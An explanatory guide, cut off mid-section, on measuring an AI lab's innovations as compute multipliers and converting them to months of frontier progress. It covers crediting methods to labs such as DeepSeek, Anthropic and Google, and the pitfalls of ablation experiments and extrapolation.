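# How to express one AI lab's innovations as compute multipliers and months of progress

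## What a compute multiplier is and what the estimate should answer

AI companies train a large language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text well. The enormous number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and so do better methods. A compute multiplier expresses an innovation's benefit as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same benefit without the innovation.

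Compute multipliers let an analyst estimate how much a single company, or "lab", has added to progress in AI. Suppose a lab such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek finds a method that improves results as much as doubling the compute would. The analyst can compare that doubling with the pace of the whole field and convert it into months of progress. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what the number should measure takes more care, and people often skip that step when they publish claims about labs.

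### An innovation as a shift of the curve

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei illustrated how capability rises with compute. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and helped document this relation when he worked at OpenAI. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain in capability. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute, capability rises in a straight line.

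If the lab finds what Amodei calls a 2x compute multiplier, it reaches 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The line moves left by the same distance at every point, because halving a number always covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

The shift can also be read vertically. A lab that still spends $10 million gets what the old method would have delivered for $20 million, which on Amodei's numbers is about 46% of the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both forms, as less compute for a fixed capability and as more capability for a fixed budget. In practice labs take the gain as capability. Amodei observes that when training gets cheaper, companies spend more on it because a smarter model is so valuable to them. An innovation therefore shows up mainly as a capability that arrives earlier, which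 is why months are a natural unit for it.

Research papers mostly use the name compute-equivalent gain for the compute multiplier. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a recipe for calculating it:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the innovation, and record its (better) performance.
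3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide: the multiplier is C′/C.

If the old method would need five times as much compute to match the new method's performance, the multiplier is 5x. Each of the runs being compared has to use its compute efficiently, with a sensible balance between model size and amount of data. Otherwise the multiplier partly measures inefficiency in the baseline run.

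Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier, relative to a stated reference method. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea as a larger compute budget: a lab that trains with 10^25 FLOP and has a 3x multiplier gets the model that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced under the reference method. The reference has to be explicit because the same training recipe might be 3x better than last year's and 100x better than one from 2017.

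The measure of performance matters just as much. Davidson and colleagues warn that a 5x gain on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Amodei likewise calls his own curve a crude average over models with different strengths. Some innovations are also worth more in large training runs than in small ones, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute and uses "multiplier" only for its value at one chosen compute level.

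Amodei's example is in dollars, and an innovation can save money without reducing FLOP. He counts a better way of running the model on its chips as a compute multiplier and says that new generations of hardware have the same effect, but neither necessarily changes the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues point to Flash Attention, a technique that makes training faster without altering the FLOP count. This matters for DeepSeek because Amodei describes its innovations as mostly ones of engineering efficiency, so a multiplier measured in FLOP may leave out some of the money it saved.

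Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean a fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed capability. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that seven years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network, developers could match its performance with 44 times less compute.

"Algorithmic progress" here includes better data as well as better algorithms, since both lower the compute requirement. This makes the name slightly misleading, as Epoch AI admits. Data may even account for most of the progress. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0x, and the newer recipes gave 3.7x. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they suspect that careful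 data selection matters less for big models. Still, an estimate that counts a lab's architectures but ignores its data work could miss the larger part of its contribution.

### Why the arithmetic uses logarithms

To combine the compute multipliers of independent innovations, we multiply them. If one innovation is worth 1.5x and another 2x, the first cuts the compute needed to two thirds of the original amount and the second halves what remains. That leaves one third, so the combined multiplier is 3x.

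Adding the two gains gives the wrong answer. An improvement of 50% and one of 100% sum to 150%, while the true improvement is 200%. Logarithms fix this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log₁₀ 1.5 + log₁₀ 2 = 0.176 + 0.301 = 0.477 = log₁₀ 3

The sum lets us divide credit between innovations, which raw multipliers don't. In the example, the 1.5x innovation accounts for 37% of the total (0.176 out of 0.477) and the 2x innovation for 63%, whichever came first. Logarithms also convert easily to time, because if effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, equal logarithms correspond to equal numbers of months. Many writers work directly in orders of magnitude, which are base-ten logarithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* treats six orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase in effective compute, as a unit of future progress.

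The rule applies only to independent innovations, and real innovations often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the components of a modern language model one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a gain of 21.7x over an older type of network called the LSTM. When they compared the complete modern model with the LSTM, they found a gain of 7.9x. They explain the difference by analogy with cars. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. In the same way, removing one component at a time from a modern model can exaggerate each component's value.

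Patel and Han had a milder version of this problem. They describe the gains from data and from recipes as mostly independent, but the two rates, 1.51x and 1.24x a year, multiply to 1.87x, while the joint gain they measured was 1.57x. Over six years, the multiplied rate compounds to about 44x and the measured rate to about 15x.

In both studies, the logarithm of the measured total multiplier is roughly 70% of the sum of the logarithms of the individual multipliers. Two experiments on very small models are weak evidence for a specific correction factor. But multiplying the separate results gave too high a total both times, so a total calculated this way is likely an overestimate.

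### Two different questions about a lab

"How good are this lab's innovations?" can refer to two things. The first is relative efficiency, which is how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute compared with its rivals at the same date. The second is the lab's contribution to the frontier, the highest capability any lab has reached. This contribution is how much later the frontier would have reached a given capability if the lab had never existed.

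A lab's relative efficiency can differ greatly from its contribution to the frontier. Suppose a large lab trains with 10^26 FLOP using ordinary methods, while a small lab has secret methods worth 4x but can afford only 10^25 FLOP. The small lab's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its best model is still well behind that of the large lab, which has 2.5 times as much effective compute. If the small lab had never existed, the frontier would have reached every capability on the same day, so its contribution to the frontier is zero despite its 4x relative efficiency.

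Suppose the small lab then publishes its methods and the large lab adopts them. The large lab's next run, with no more chips than before, provides 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The small lab's methods have moved the frontier by a factor of four, but the small lab has lost its efficiency advantage. A lab that publishes everything may therefore look ordinary in a comparison of efficiency, even though it contributed a lot, because other labs now use its methods.

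Even then, the contribution is only as large as the time it saved. If the large lab was a month from finding the same methods, the small lab brought them forward by a month. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, could not have stayed undiscovered for long, because at today's scale even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM. No experiment can confirm this counterfactual claim. If it is right, the Transformer has an enormous multiplier but a much more modest effect on where the frontier stands today.

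Statistical comparisons of released models measure how efficiently labs use compute relative to one another. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni, 2026) separates the effect of scale from progress that all developers share and from effects specific to each company. The company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance, so some labs get more from their compute than others. Whether the frontier would have reached the same point later without those labs is a separate question. Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni find that growth in compute dominates at the frontier.

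DeepSeek shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Its DeepSeek-V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to leading American models on some tasks at a much lower reported training cost, and many people took this as proof of a breakthrough. Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7–10 months older "for a good deal less cost". But costs across the field had been falling quickly during those months, so a comparison with older models credits DeepSeek with everyone's progress as well as its own. Amodei concluded that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend.

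He had reasons to play the model down, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips. He also gave only a rough figure for what Anthropic had spent. But he allowed that American labs would adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency innovations they had not already discovered, so by his own account DeepSeek may have contributed something to the frontier. How much depends on what the American labs privately knew at the time, which outsiders cannot observe.

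### The procedure

To estimate a lab's contribution to the frontier, an analyst first lists the lab's innovations and decides which are its own. The next step is to estimate the gross multiplier, which is the lab's whole gain before any deduction. This estimate can come from experiments that train models with and without an innovation, from a regression (a statistical fit) across released models that isolates the lab's average advantage at equal compute, or from a share of field-wide algorithmic progress that the analyst assigns to the lab. The analyst converts the multiplier into months by comparing its logarithm with the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier, then subtracts the months of progress that other labs would have achieved anyway. The remaining months correspond to the net multiplier, the part of the gain that the frontier would have lacked without the lab. The final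 estimate should be a range, because every step introduces an error and the errors compound. Someone who cares only about relative efficiency can skip the later steps and divide the lab's gross multiplier by its rivals' multiplier over the same reference method.

### Where the unit breaks down

Distillation is the most common reason a multiplier misleads. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with little training compute. Epoch AI notes that the usual accounting counts only the student's training compute. The student then appears to have a very large multiplier, although achieving it also required the compute used to train the teacher.

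The gain from distillation is also limited to capabilities that existing models already have. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach capabilities below that run's level, but it does not let another 10^25 FLOP run exceed that level. A lab that distils a rival's model can therefore look extremely efficient without advancing the frontier. Amodei declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value.

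Compute multipliers are also hard to interpret when a new method does something the old one could hardly do at all. If the old method's performance levels off below the new one's, no amount of compute lets it catch up. Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier in that case as undefined; informally, it is infinite. Finite multipliers can look odd too. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human examples and preferences to follow instructions, at more than 3,900x for following instructions, more than 130x on some other language benchmarks and nothing on many more. The 3,900x figure is so large mostly because extra training on raw text does little to improve instruction following, so it should not be recorded in a lab's account as a 3,900-fold advance in AI.

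A broad measure of capability reduces such extremes, but it doesn't help when no multiplier exists. When none exists, the analyst can still estimate how long other labs would have taken to find the method and record that number of months directly.

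## Listing the lab's innovations and deciding whose they are

An analyst who builds a lab's gross multiplier up from individual innovations first needs a list of them. Omitting a method leaves its contribution out of the total, and listing the same method for two labs overstates the field's progress.

### A catalogue to copy

Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, contains a catalogue that is a good template. Barnett wanted to know how much computing power people need to invent better training methods. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail, and added three predecessors (LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2). He listed the methods used in these models and traced each one to the paper that introduced it. This produced 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training,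 in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

Listing innovations from finished models excludes famous papers whose ideas nobody uses in practice. It also lets in some methods with a weaker claim to inclusion, since Barnett counted those that only inspired a modification, provided the developers cited them.

For each innovation, Barnett recorded the date, the model that used it, the kind of improvement, the sector and country of origin, and the compute used in the original experiments. He also marked 13 methods that do the same mathematics more efficiently, including Flash Attention and several ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips. A multiplier measured in FLOP captures little or none of their benefit, so an analyst who cares about cost has to value more than a third of the catalogue in some other way.

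To credit a lab, the analyst needs some further columns: who first proposed the method, who first made it work in a large model, which labs adopted it, and whether the date comes from a publication or from inference. Barnett's table doesn't name companies, but the authors' employers are easy to look up. Sorting the papers by main employer gives roughly this breakdown:

| Origin | Innovations | Examples |
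|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | Flash Attention; AdamW, a rule for updating a model's numbers during training |
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | The Transformer; a rule for balancing model size against data |
| Meta | 5 | A way of splitting a model across chips; training a model to predict several words ahead |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory needed to generate text |
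| Other companies | 12 | Memory-saving methods from Microsoft; parallel training methods from Nvidia |

Both labs relied mostly on other people's work. Meta developed 4 of the 24 innovations in Llama 3, and DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3. (Five innovations appear in both models.)

Even five may be too many to credit to DeepSeek. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation. Two of the five also build directly on other researchers' ideas. DeepSeek tested a method for teaching models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2022, and developed its own version of predicting several words ahead, which Meta researchers had published eight months earlier. The other three are multi-head latent attention and two improvements to "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each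 word. Amodei, writing as a competitor, named the same two areas as V3's real advances.

These counts can't serve as shares of credit, because they give the Transformer the same weight as a small adjustment. They also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work into separate innovations. An earlier inventory, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), lists 26 innovations from companies and credits 14 to Google, 5 to OpenAI and 3 to Meta. Three of the 26 come from the paper that introduced the Transformer, which Barnett counts as one innovation.

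Cottier and colleagues also counted how many of ten large language models had adopted each innovation. They found 55 adoptions for Google's innovations, 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's. Each company averaged about four adoptions per innovation, so weighting by adoption barely changes their shares. But removing one debatable entry, designing prompts that teach a model a task by example, would have put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

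### Proposer, scaler and adopter

To find who first proposed an innovation, Cottier and colleagues looked for the earliest publication that introduced it, including preprints, among the works their sources cited directly or indirectly. Some cases were still hard to settle. Several early papers move a normalisation step within the Transformer in slightly different ways, and later developers disagree about which one to cite. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard way of keeping a model's numbers small, because it comes from much older statistics.

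The proposer may also have done only part of the work. The oldest entry in Barnett's catalogue is warp specialisation, a technique for programming graphics chips that university researchers published in 2014, three years before the Transformer. DeepSeek used it a decade later to train a language model. It would be odd to give those researchers all the credit for what it saved DeepSeek. Barnett acknowledges that his figures cover only the paper that introduced each method, and that showing a method still works at scale can take far more computing than the original experiments. The lab that shows a method works at scale, the scaler, deserves credit too.

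Multi-query attention shows why the analyst should record both dates. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and at each step it reloads stored information about everything that came before. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) reduced the amount to reload by letting the parts of the model that look back over the text share a single store. Shazeer, then at Google, tested this on a translation model with 211 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model generated text about twelve times faster, with slightly lower quality on most measures and hardly any change in training time.

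According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the benefits of multi-query attention weren't obvious at first because small models had little trouble with memory. They became important as models grew, and developers built the method into large models such as PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder. Shazeer had already measured the speed-up in 2019, so anyone who read the paper could see the benefit, but few people had a model large enough to need it.

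PaLM was also a Google model, so Google both proposed the innovation and was early to scale it. The date still matters, because PaLM came out in 2022, and an analyst who dates the contribution to 2019 credits Google with about two and a half years of progress that hadn't yet reached large models. A lab's contribution to the frontier is better dated from the innovation's first use in a model near the frontier. Falcon's developers adopted the innovation, so they get no credit for inventing it, although it made their own model more efficient.

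Google's *GQA* (2023) later addressed the same memory problem with a compromise in which groups of attention heads share a store, and Meta used it in Llama 3. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored information. DeepSeek should get credit only for the improvement over the best method already available, because a multiplier measured against the original Transformer would include Google's work.

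Multi-query attention also doesn't fit well in a list of compute multipliers, because it mainly makes a trained model more efficient to run. It may matter more for training now that labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from how well it did.

If one lab proposes a method and another makes it work at scale, no formula determines how to divide the credit. The analyst can calculate the result twice, crediting the whole gain first to the proposer and then to the scaler, and report both figures. If the figures are close, the choice has little effect on the estimate.

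### When the inventors change employer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as the model, its data and its training compute grow. They used this pattern to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. All ten authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and Kaplan also listed Johns Hopkins University. In 2021, four of them (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) co-founded Anthropic. Does the paper belong on OpenAI's list or Anthropic's?

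Whether the paper counts as OpenAI's or Anthropic's depends on what the estimate is for. If the estimate is of how much later the frontier would have reached a given point without Anthropic, the paper counts as OpenAI's, because it already existed when Anthropic began. If the estimate is of what this group of researchers has contributed over their careers, they get the credit wherever they worked. Amodei takes the second view when he writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws "back when we worked at OpenAI". His claim about the people is fair, but it doesn't make the work Anthropic's.

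The choice also affects two other innovations in the inventory by Cottier and colleagues: prompts that teach by example, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. Amodei co-wrote the papers behind both before Anthropic was founded. Moving all three innovations to Anthropic would cut OpenAI's total on that list from five to two.

When estimating a lab's contribution, the better default is to credit each innovation to the firm where it was developed, and the analyst should apply the same rule to every lab. What Anthropic's founders learned at OpenAI will still show up in Anthropic's relative efficiency, because a comparison of released models reflects everything a lab's staff know, wherever they learned it.

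Barnett's method would give the paper no credit under either rule. Llama 3's developers drew on DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws, which revised the earlier laws, and Barnett doesn't trace innovations back to the work they built on. A list made from current models therefore undercounts ideas that someone has since improved.

### Data and environments from suppliers

Labs pay outside companies for expert-written answers and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring that a model can practise on. Some of the credit for the resulting improvement in the labs' models belongs to these suppliers.

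A useful test is whether a rival could have bought the same thing. If a supplier sells the same environments to every lab, the gain is part of field-wide progress and should not be on the buyer's list. If the lab designed the tasks and paid a contractor only to build them, most of the credit is the lab's. Many purchases fall between these two cases, and the contracts are usually private, so the analyst can only enter a range, which may run from none of the gain to nearly all of it.

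Data innovations are easy to undercount. Only 4 of Barnett's 36 innovations concern data or how developers split text into tokens, even though newer data brought larger gains than newer training recipes in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments.

### Anthropic's contributions

Barnett's catalogue contains no innovation developed at Anthropic. But the company has published and released a good deal, and the analyst has to decide which of its contributions a compute multiplier can express. A contribution has a plausible training-compute equivalent if more training compute would have improved the same thing. The analyst can then ask, at least in principle, how much more compute would have produced the same improvement.

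Training from AI feedback partly passes this test. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model then judges, in place of humans, which of two answers is less harmful. An analyst could train one model with this feedback and one without it, and estimate how much extra compute the second would need to match the first on some measure. But a compute multiplier would leave out most of the method's value, because the method mainly saves human labour and was meant to make the model harmless, which extra training on raw text doesn't reliably do.

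Coding agents are a better fit, because models trained with more compute also complete more programming tasks. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's model read and edit files and run commands. Outsiders can test how much the program helps by running the same model with and without it, but they can't easily isolate the effect of the model's training for this kind of work, because Anthropic hasn't published the details. Anthropic didn't originate the idea, since researchers at Princeton had published a coding agent called SWE-agent in 2024.

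Computer use is similar. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic announced a model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. A compute multiplier is plausible for tasks that earlier models sometimes completed, but there is none for tasks they always failed.

Long context windows mostly fail the test. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic announced in *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) that it had extended its model's window to about 75,000 words. A model with a short window can't read a long book in one go, however much compute went into training it. A method that used less compute to train a model to handle long texts would have a multiplier, but Anthropic didn't publish the method it used. For the longer window itself, the analyst can record how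 many months passed before other labs offered the same.

Interpretability research has no plausible equivalent in compute. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a small language model's internal activity into features that people could understand. This work contributed to science and perhaps to safety, but it didn't make the model more capable. If Anthropic later used such findings to train better models, the improvement in training would get its own entry.

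### What secrecy hides

We can infer little about how inventive Anthropic is from its absence from the catalogue. Barnett could trace methods only in models whose developers had described them, and he lists the exclusion of closed systems as a limitation. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues likewise left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 because too little was public about how the developers had built them. Such lists therefore credit labs that publish their methods and may omit equally good methods from closed labs.

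In Anthropic's case, the gap is partly due to policy. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. So its published record leans towards work such as Constitutional AI and interpretability, which compute multipliers measure poorly. Anthropic is most likely to withhold the training methods that have the clearest multipliers.

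The unpublished share of a lab's innovations could be large. Amodei says every frontier AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers, many of them small, at around 1.2x. Five independent gains of that size would combine to about 2.5x, though none would be big enough to attract attention. Amodei runs a closed lab and has an interest in presenting it as inventive, and he gives no list that an outsider could check. Still, his claim also covers his competitors, and companies that spend so much on research probably find more than they publish.

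Secrecy also makes publication dates misleading. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the full method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model. An analyst who went by publication dates would name DeepSeek as the originator, although Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicated o1. The better entry credits OpenAI with first making the method work, on a date inferred from the product release, and DeepSeek with reproducing it and publishing how.

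Long context windows may be another example. Barnett's catalogue includes two methods for handling longer texts, one from Meta and one from university researchers, both dated autumn 2023. Anthropic had already released its longer window in May of that year. It may have used a similar method or a quite different one, but either way it gets no credit in a list compiled from papers.

The list of innovations may be nearly complete for a lab that publishes as much as DeepSeek. For Anthropic or OpenAI, it should include a separate entry for unpublished gains, which the analyst will have to estimate from indirect evidence, such as how capable the lab's released models are for the compute that went into them.

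## Measuring the multiplier of a single innovation

When a lab describes an innovation well enough for others to rebuild it, researchers can measure its multiplier by training models with and without it. They call this an ablation experiment because they often start from a complete method and remove one component.

### From two curves to a multiplier

A single pair of training runs can show that an innovation helps at one size. It can't show how much extra compute the old method would need to catch up, so the analyst has to draw a curve for each method:

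1. Choose the reference method and adjust its settings until further adjustment stops helping.
2. Train the reference method at several compute levels, ideally spread over a factor of a hundred or more. Do the same with the innovation added, and tune its settings just as carefully.
3. Measure the loss of every finished model on the same text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.
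4. Fit a curve to each set of results.
5. Pick a loss, read off the compute at which each curve reaches it, and divide the old method's compute by the new one's.

The fitted curve usually has this form:

loss = E + k × C^(−a)

C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however much compute the developer spends, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. If both methods have the same E, the old method needs compute C′ to match what the new one achieves with C, and solving for C′/C gives the multiplier:

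m(C) = (k_old / k_new)^(1/a_old) × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent.

Suppose we measure compute in units of 10^18 FLOP and the experiments give k = 1.00 and a = 0.10 for the old method, and k = 0.90 and a = 0.11 for the new one. The losses below exclude the irreducible part.

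| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's loss | New method's loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.9x |
| 10^19 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 3.6x |
| 10^20 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 4.5x |

In the first row, a 10% lower loss corresponds to almost three times the compute because the curves are so flat. The exponents in this example are realistic. Gundlach and colleagues list values between 0.09 and 0.15 from their own and others' experiments. With an exponent of 0.10, a 1% error in the measured loss changes the multiplier by about 10%. One of the small 1.2x innovations that Amodei describes would lower the loss by less than 2%, so careless tuning can easily hide such a gain or produce a false one.

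Extrapolation makes these errors much larger. At 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a multiplier of 14x. But if the new method's exponent were 0.105 or 0.115 instead of 0.11, the multiplier would be 6x or 32x, even though the loss at 10^20 FLOP would differ by only about 0.01.

A multiplier that varies with scale also needs to be labeled with the scale at which it was measured, which could be either method's compute. In the first row of the table, the new method used 10^18 FLOP and the old one would need 2.9 × 10^18. Davidson and colleagues' recipe starts from the new method's compute, while Gundlach and colleagues define their function by the old method's. The choice hardly matters for a gain of 1.2x, but for a gain of 100x the two labels differ by a factor of 100. Stating the loss at which the curves were compared avoids this ambiguity.

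### How much the Transformer was worth

Gundlach and colleagues used experiments like these to find out which inventions accounted for the gains in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier statistical estimate had put at 22,000x in total.

They first changed one component at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step to its modern position gave a compute multiplier of 1.87x. AdamW gave 1.67x over stochastic gradient descent, a simpler and older optimizer (a rule for updating the model's parameters). A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, a newer activation function gave 1.17x, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Together, these changes could explain only a small part of the 22,000x.

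Next, they compared three complete designs over a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and an LSTM of the kind used before the Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate in the same way for each design and fitted power laws to the best results.

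As they grew, the modern and retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer components gave roughly the same gain at every size. The LSTM fell increasingly behind. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (about 10^15 FLOP for the Transformer) and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (about 3 × 10^16 FLOP for the Transformer).

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM at that scale. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for 352x of this, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for another 3.7x. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2020 gave too little weight to data, and DeepMind's 2022 rule corrected this. The two rules give similar results at small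 scales, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow. Together, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 3.7x is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that developers followed OpenAI's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the lab knows whether they did. An analyst who credits DeepMind with the full 3.7x therefore credits it with correcting a mistake that some labs may not have made.

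The 3,360x is also far less certain than the 7.9x and 29x. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The researchers estimate the 3,360x at a compute level more than 400,000 times higher than the one where they read the 29x gap. They calculate that changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x.

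The paper's revisions show the same fragility. An earlier version gave gaps of 6.28x and 26x at the two losses, close to the current figures, but put the 2023 total at 6,930x, about twice the current estimate. It also extended the curves to 2025 and arrived at 21,400x. Readers may still come across these numbers, but they have been superseded.

### Stating the scale and the reference

The Transformer's entry on Google's list could be 7.9x, 29x or several hundred, depending on how much compute the models use. An estimate of a lab's contribution to the frontier should use the multiplier at the scale of frontier models at the time the innovation came into use. If the experiments stop far short of that scale, the entry should be a range, and the range should be wider when the gap is larger.

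The choice of reference method can change the multiplier even more. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Every model in the series has the same multiplier, about 2x, when compared with an ordinary Transformer, but the multiplier rises with each model when the reference is an LSTM, because LSTMs use large amounts of compute inefficiently. A lab that invented nothing and only trained larger models each year would therefore seem to make rapid algorithmic progress if measured against the LSTM.

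The baseline should be the best method already available to other labs, as with DeepSeek's attention method. A complete entry might read "1.3x over AdamW, with separate tuning, for models of 500 million parameters". Without the baseline, tuning and model size, the multiplier is hard to interpret and can't be safely combined with others.

The same issue affects estimates for the whole field. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) interpret Gundlach and colleagues' results as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the frontier. A published method whose benefit grows with scale is worth more to a lab with a large computing budget than to a lab with a small one.

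### What appears in small experiments

Outsiders can usually afford only small training runs, so they may miss gains that need scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem by training shrunken versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in two sizes for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the multiplier by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

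| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Flash Attention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| These three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Layer normalisation and rotary encoding helped at both sizes. Flash Attention barely changed the number of operations, as expected, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which the model processes each word using only some of the earlier words, made the smaller model worse. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that innovations like the first three help at any scale, while those like the last two help only in large models.

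The results support that conclusion less well than the summary suggests. Under that conclusion, the combined gain of up to 3.5x should hold at any scale, but it fell to 1.8x when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the gain would keep falling.

The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542). By the study's definition, their multipliers should be above 1x, but it reports 0.93x and 0.96x. Sparse attention also reached a lower loss than layer normalisation, which has a reported multiplier of 1.42x. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these two methods didn't help the smaller model than that they didn't help the larger one.

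Josephson, who worked on the study, lists further limits. The team measured only pre-training loss and kept the data fixed, so the results leave out better data and everything developers do after pre-training. The runs were also short, at 50,000 steps, which is less than a tenth of what the full-size model needs. Leading labs can do much better because they can test ideas on dozens or hundreds of the fastest chips. Josephson suspects that such mid-sized experiments are enough to identify many scale-dependent innovations. If so, a lab's internal estimates may be considerably better than outsiders' estimates, but outsiders rarely see them.

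For methods they couldn't test, Sanderson and colleagues took multipliers from published comparisons, which need even more care. They credit mixture of experts with 7x to 11x. The lower figure comes from a comparison in which both models used the same number of operations per word. The upper figure is the number of chip-hours Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model (30.84 million) divided by the number DeepSeek used for V3 (2.788 million). That ratio includes every difference between the two models, from the chips to the training data. An analyst who credited DeepSeek with 11x for mixture of experts and then added its other innovations would count those other innovations twice. Gundlach and colleagues also reviewed the published comparisons and settled on at most 2x for mixture of experts.

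### Weak baselines

Researchers who invent a method spend more effort making it work than improving the method it is meant to replace. The old method then performs worse than it could, and the new one gets credit for the difference.

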